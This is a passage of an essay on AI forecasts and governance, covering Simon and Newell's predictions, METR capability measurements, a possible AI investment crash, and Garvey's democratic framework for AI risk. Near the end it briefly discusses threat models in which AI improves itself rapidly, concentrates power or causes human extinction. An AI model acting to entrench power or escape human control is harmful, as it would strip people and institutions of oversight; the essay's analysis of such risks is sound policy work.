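A person, Alpöge, shared in that last discovery. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But with so many other results, it would be hard to argue that none meets the prediction, which came true nearly sixty years late.

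The Riemann proof also answers part of Taube's complaint, because nobody had to trust AI researchers to judge their own work. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs. But the proof is hard for people to understand. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", Romero reports. The proof also doesn't settle whether the brain is a machine, since a computer can prove a theorem without working as a brain does.

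The music prediction is the hardest to judge. In Garvey's short version, a computer would "write music", but one at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet by 1957. The full prediction was that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in a computer's music. Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, discusses EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, as a candidate. Another participant in that discussion thought it might fool some listeners, but called it computer-assisted composition. Fooling listeners shows that an imitation is good, which isn't what Simon and Newell predicted. The critic Lebrecht (2009) heard ten pieces by a later program of Cope's and found pastiches of Rachmaninov, Debussy and others, with nothing original in them. One hostile critic can't settle whether the prediction was eventually met, but it had certainly failed by its deadline.

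For ARPA, which was funding the work in the 1960s, these were broken promises, because a theorem proved in 2026 was no use to a funder who expected one by 1968. But the same record shows that the early optimists were wrong mainly about how long machines would take. Experts have lately made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026.

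Machines have not fulfilled Simon and Newell's largest promise, that they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The evaluation group METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but automatic checking is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

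### A crash could come even if the technology works

The historical case for another crash is weak, because it rests on two booms, and Haigh doubts that a winter followed the first. Funders also look less likely now to lose faith because the machines fall short, as happened in earlier crashes. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

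These numbers don't show that AI is a good investment. Investors can lose money on a technology that works as promised, because they also need revenue to exceed costs. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre because it expects to earn $3 billion a year, but competition forces prices down and it earns only $1 billion. It may be unable to repay the loan even if its models are excellent. Something similar happened after 2000, when the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value while internet use kept growing.

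American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, according to a Brookings researcher quoted in Transformer. Much of that money is spent years before anyone can know what the computing power will earn. If investors lost confidence, companies would have less money to train new models, so progress could slow even though existing models kept working.

Faster AI progress might prevent this. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that continued, companies could get better models for the same money. But their competitors would benefit too, and prices might fall as quickly as costs. The promise most likely to fail in this boom is therefore about profits, and Simon and Newell made no such promise.

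## Would more democratic decisions make AI safer?

Engineers can make an AI system more reliable without changing who decides how to use it. Suppose a city buys cameras that recognise faces. Training the software better may stop it from confusing one person with another, but the police can still use it to identify people at a protest, and those people had no say in the purchase. Garvey observed in 2017 that people working to reduce AI risk concentrated on narrow technical questions of safety and largely ignored the economic, social and political setting in which others decide to build risky systems. He therefore called purely technical approaches insufficient.

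Garvey's thesis gives a reason to think the setting matters. If a small group makes the decisions and keeps the profits while most people bear the danger, the group will accept more danger than everyone else would. Economists are familiar with this problem, and governments also try to solve it with taxes and with laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause. But someone has to decide what counts as damage, and Garvey wants the people at risk to help decide. The argument is weaker for extinction, which would kill the decision makers too. They might still accept more danger than others would, because they would gain the most if all went well.

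*The Last Vote* (2025), a paper on governing language models, makes the same complaint. It criticises the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders for treating governance as "a problem of optimization rather than democratic authorization".

### Access and control

Microsoft, Google, IBM and other companies had already said they wanted to "democratise" AI, by which they meant offering free code libraries and other tools to outside developers. Garvey (2018), in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear how this differed from earlier movements for free software and open access. Garvey later told Stanford HAI that the companies' version was economic, since it gave people access to a product, while political democratisation means "something more like popular control".

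The companies' version doesn't always include much access either. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and promised in the same announcement to keep "democratizing" OpenAI's research, as The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* points out. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) draws the same distinction as Garvey, reserving the term "democratic AI" for systems that democratic bodies have substantively influenced or directly controlled.

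Wider access to a model can even reduce control over it. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can run and change the model. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, neither the company nor a government can recall the copies.

Garvey wants popular control mainly because it should lead to better decisions. Garvey told Stanford HAI that democratic decision making produces more intelligent outcomes overall than the alternatives, and mentioned the wisdom of crowds. Crowds judge best when their members make different mistakes. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, the high and low guesses tend to cancel out, but not if everyone has read the same wrong figure in the newspaper. A public that has heard mostly hype about AI might share the experts' errors, so Garvey's proposal also depends on how people are informed.

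### Intelligent Trial and Error

Garvey's method for popular control is Intelligent Trial and Error (ITE), a set of strategies developed by Ned Woodhouse, Garvey's adviser at Rensselaer. ITE began when Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many warnings. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had expected to find that regulators had botched the job, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process" with five elements: protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance, setting priorities and learning from experience.

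Genetic engineering came closest to using the whole system. In the 1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six classes of experiments and allowed the rest only under containment. This included physical barriers and biological containment, which meant using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. As researchers gained experience without accidents, the NIH lifted all the bans and most of the containment rules.

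Woodhouse later combined this work with democratic theory. The version that Garvey applied to AI also has five strategies, but they are not the original five. Public deliberation, democratic decision making and appropriate expertise are new, while prudence and preparation for learning cover most of the old list. Setting priorities is no longer a strategy of its own. Each strategy has four questions, which make up the thesis's twenty-point framework:

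| Strategy | Questions |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | Did it begin early? Do people debate as many different concerns as feasible? How well informed are they? Is the debate deep and recurring? |
| Democratic decision making | Do all significant stakeholders have representatives? Is the process highly transparent? Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? Do several groups share the authority to decide? |
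| Prudence | Are there strict precautions from the start? Are there extra ones for worst cases and unknown dangers? Does use grow gradually? How easily can people recall, change or end the technology? |
| Preparation for learning | How strict is testing before sale? Do groups with different interests monitor the technology, with enough money to do it well? What capacity is there to correct errors? How strong are the incentives to correct them? |
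| Appropriate expertise | What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? Does anyone study how organisations could learn better? How much expert advice do disadvantaged groups get? How many skilled communicators take part? |

An evaluator gives each answer one to five points and adds them up, for a maximum of 100, so the lowest possible grade is 20%, not zero. A larger problem is that all the questions count equally. A technology with the worst possible score for initial precautions and full marks on everything else would get 96%, even if the missing precaution was the one that would have prevented a disaster. The grade is more useful as a checklist of weaknesses than as a measure of safety.

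Garvey didn't grade AI in the 2018 paper, but named four barriers. Talk of inevitable progress reduces public debate to being for or against AI. Military and industrial decisions are opaque and exclude most of the people they affect. The speed of research discourages precautions and leaves no time to respond to consequences. Garvey also doubted that industry groups such as the Partnership on AI could deal with their members' conflicts of interest.

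### An example: training on personal data

The twenty questions suggest what a representative of the public could do in Garvey's example of data used without consent. A social network might, for instance, want to train a chatbot on its users' messages.

Deliberation would have to begin before the company collects the messages, because their influence is hard to remove from a finished model. It should include the people mentioned in their friends' messages, who never agreed to anything. Participants would need to know that models sometimes repeat their training text. If the company later wanted to use the same data to judge loan applications, the discussion would have to start again.

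In a democratic process, the users' representatives would share the power to approve the project. The company would have to show that its plan was acceptable, whereas today users often have to discover the practice and then prove it harmed them. Garvey accepts some hierarchy, because decisions made without it can take too long.

A prudent company would leave out private messages, train a small model first and check whether strangers could extract personal details from it. It would also record which data went into which model, so that it could withdraw a model and train a new one without the disputed messages. To prepare for learning, someone would have to pay privacy groups to keep testing the chatbot after its release, and fines would have to exceed what the company gained by ignoring a leak. Most users can't judge a company's claim that its data is anonymous, so they would need expert advisers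 who don't work for the company.

None of this guarantees that the public would protect its privacy, since users might accept the plan in exchange for a free chatbot. Garvey's paper also gives no rule for choosing the representatives or settling their disagreements. But each question points to something a law or a company could change.

### Terminator Syndrome

AI experts may see little point in consulting the public if they have "Terminator Syndrome", the belief that public worries about AI come from negative, film-inspired news coverage. Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested part of this belief by analysing news from 1956 to 2018 with Google's sentiment analysis tool. They found no support for the claim that coverage was negative, and Medical Xpress (2020) reports that most of it was positive.

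The tool scores each text for how positive or negative its language is and how much emotion it contains. GDELT's *Announcing the Global Entity Graph (GEG) Neural Sentiment Dataset* describes the use of the same tool on more than 103 million news articles. The tool measures tone, which is different from opinion. A calm article about millions of lost jobs may score as neutral, and a cheerful one about a company's profits may score as positive even if it says little about AI. The tool analyzes only text, so it would miss a photograph of a killer robot above a balanced article. It also can't detect what journalists leave out. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that stories about AI in medical screening and diagnosis rarely mention ethical, legal and social issues.

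Other studies of the period had similar results to Garvey and Maskal's. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* found that discussion of AI in the *New York Times* was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic over thirty years. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that 78 of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health were positive and four were negative.

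More recent coverage seems less favorable to AI. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global news in which most headlines about AI were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that frightening ones matter even if they are a small share. This is a fair objection to relying on averages, since people may remember one alarming headline better than ten dull ones. However, counting headlines can't show that they made anyone afraid.

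Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* lists the team's remedies, including better education and more responsible reporting. Garvey would probably see this as another case of treating public concern as something to correct. Journalists may also be too favorable to AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writes that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and that journalists often take claims at face value. The origin of a worry doesn't settle whether it is justified. Someone who first thought about autonomous weapons while watching a film may still have good reasons to oppose them.

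### Who averted the earlier catastrophes?

The history behind ITE supports caution more clearly than it supports popular control. The NIH, an agency that funds medical research, handled the most successful case. Critics suspected the agency and the scientists of bias, but Morone and Woodhouse found the critics' arguments unpersuasive and thought the strategy was sound regardless. Many people considered the early regulation of nuclear power badly flawed because outsiders had so little chance to examine it, yet by 1988 American reactors had run for more than two decades without significant harm to public health.

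Pesticides are a better example for Garvey. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that the new sprays were killing their bees. Fruit growers doubted them at first, so entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. A century later, workers at a Texas factory that made the pesticide leptophos developed severe nervous disorders. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the chemical for use on lettuce and tomatoes, and it withdrew approval after the press publicised the illnesses. People at risk often find errors that experts have missed. This is a strong argument for listening to them, though it doesn't show that they should make the final decision.

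The five cases also can't show which strategies helped prevent catastrophe, because Morone and Woodhouse studied only cases where catastrophe had not happened and had no failures to compare them with. They acknowledged that luck played a part and that some harm might still appear. They also left out military technology and unemployment, two of the dangers that Garvey wants to govern with a method based on their work.

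### Errors that nobody can correct

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and notice it in time. Morone and Woodhouse raised this problem themselves. Some mistakes affect the whole planet, some are irreversible, and evidence can arrive very late. It took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

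AI may also change too quickly for the method. At the pace METR has measured, the length of software tasks that models can do would grow about tenfold during a year-long public consultation. Tom Davidson, an analyst interviewed in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, warns that AI systems might soon improve themselves and compress decades of development into a few years. Democratic institutions might then struggle to keep up. Davidson also fears that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree, which would make popular control both more necessary and more difficult.

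Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, describes a tension between the conditions that help a society understand a technology and those that help it control one. According to the paper, this tension is weaker for some risks than for others, and societies have done better when they knew how a technology causes harm, even if the technology was new. Leaked personal data fits that description, but how AI might cause extinction is much more disputed.

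Prudence, which is part of Garvey's framework, addresses these objections because it doesn't rely on learning from disasters. Morone and Woodhouse likewise recommended acting before an error does serious harm. Regulators can ban a technology, limit its use, contain it, or add safeguards that keep a mistake from becoming a catastrophe. For AI, this might mean keeping a new model off the internet until outsiders have tested it, or releasing it to a few users first. These measures take time, and in 2020 Garvey called for "policy that slows the pace of innovation" so that social institutions could cope better with technological change.

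It is doubtful whether a democracy would choose to slow AI development. The greenhouse effect, the fifth case in *Averting Catastrophe*, is the least encouraging precedent. By 1988 no country had done more than research it, though scientists had warned that much of the warming from gases already released might still be to come. People depended on fossil fuels, using less of them was expensive, and no country could solve the problem alone. AI is similar in these respects. Many people use it and would lose something if it developed more slowly, and a country that slowed down alone might fear that a rival would overtake it.

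Popular control and prudence can therefore conflict, and adding up their scores hides this. If voters want AI medicines quickly and accept the danger, a slower policy would be more prudent but less democratic. The framework has no way to choose between the two. Its democratic strategies are more helpful when most people want caution but a company has a financial interest in speed, because they would give the majority some power to stop the company.

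### What public participation has achieved

There is some demand for such power. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* reports that most people want governments to act on AI, but few agree on what should come first or who should be responsible. A poll can only record this disagreement, but in the deep and recurring deliberation that Garvey recommends, people would hear one another's reasons and might change their minds.

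So far, participation has had little influence on decisions. *Why Most Efforts Towards Democratic AI Fall Short*, an essay first published on the Odyssean Institute's blog, surveys attempts by governments, companies and civil society groups to bring public input into AI, and finds very little follow-through. It also criticises advocates who treat democratic governance as a cure-all without saying how it would work or what authority it would have. It considers "Democratic Inputs", a programme in which OpenAI paid outside teams to design ways of consulting the public, one of the two most ambitious and influential efforts.

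In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and had changed some of its written rules in response. In Garvey's terms, OpenAI consulted the public without sharing any authority with it, because the company decided which suggestions to adopt and did not ask whether it should build more powerful models.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a similar gap. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the public report incidents. These rules would improve AI's score for transparency and monitoring, but they give the public no part in a company's decision to train or release a model. Voters have some indirect influence, since elected legislators passed the law,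 and they could elect people who would let the state block a release. A legislature may be a more realistic route to popular control than giving every stakeholder a say in every laboratory's decisions, but it is slow.
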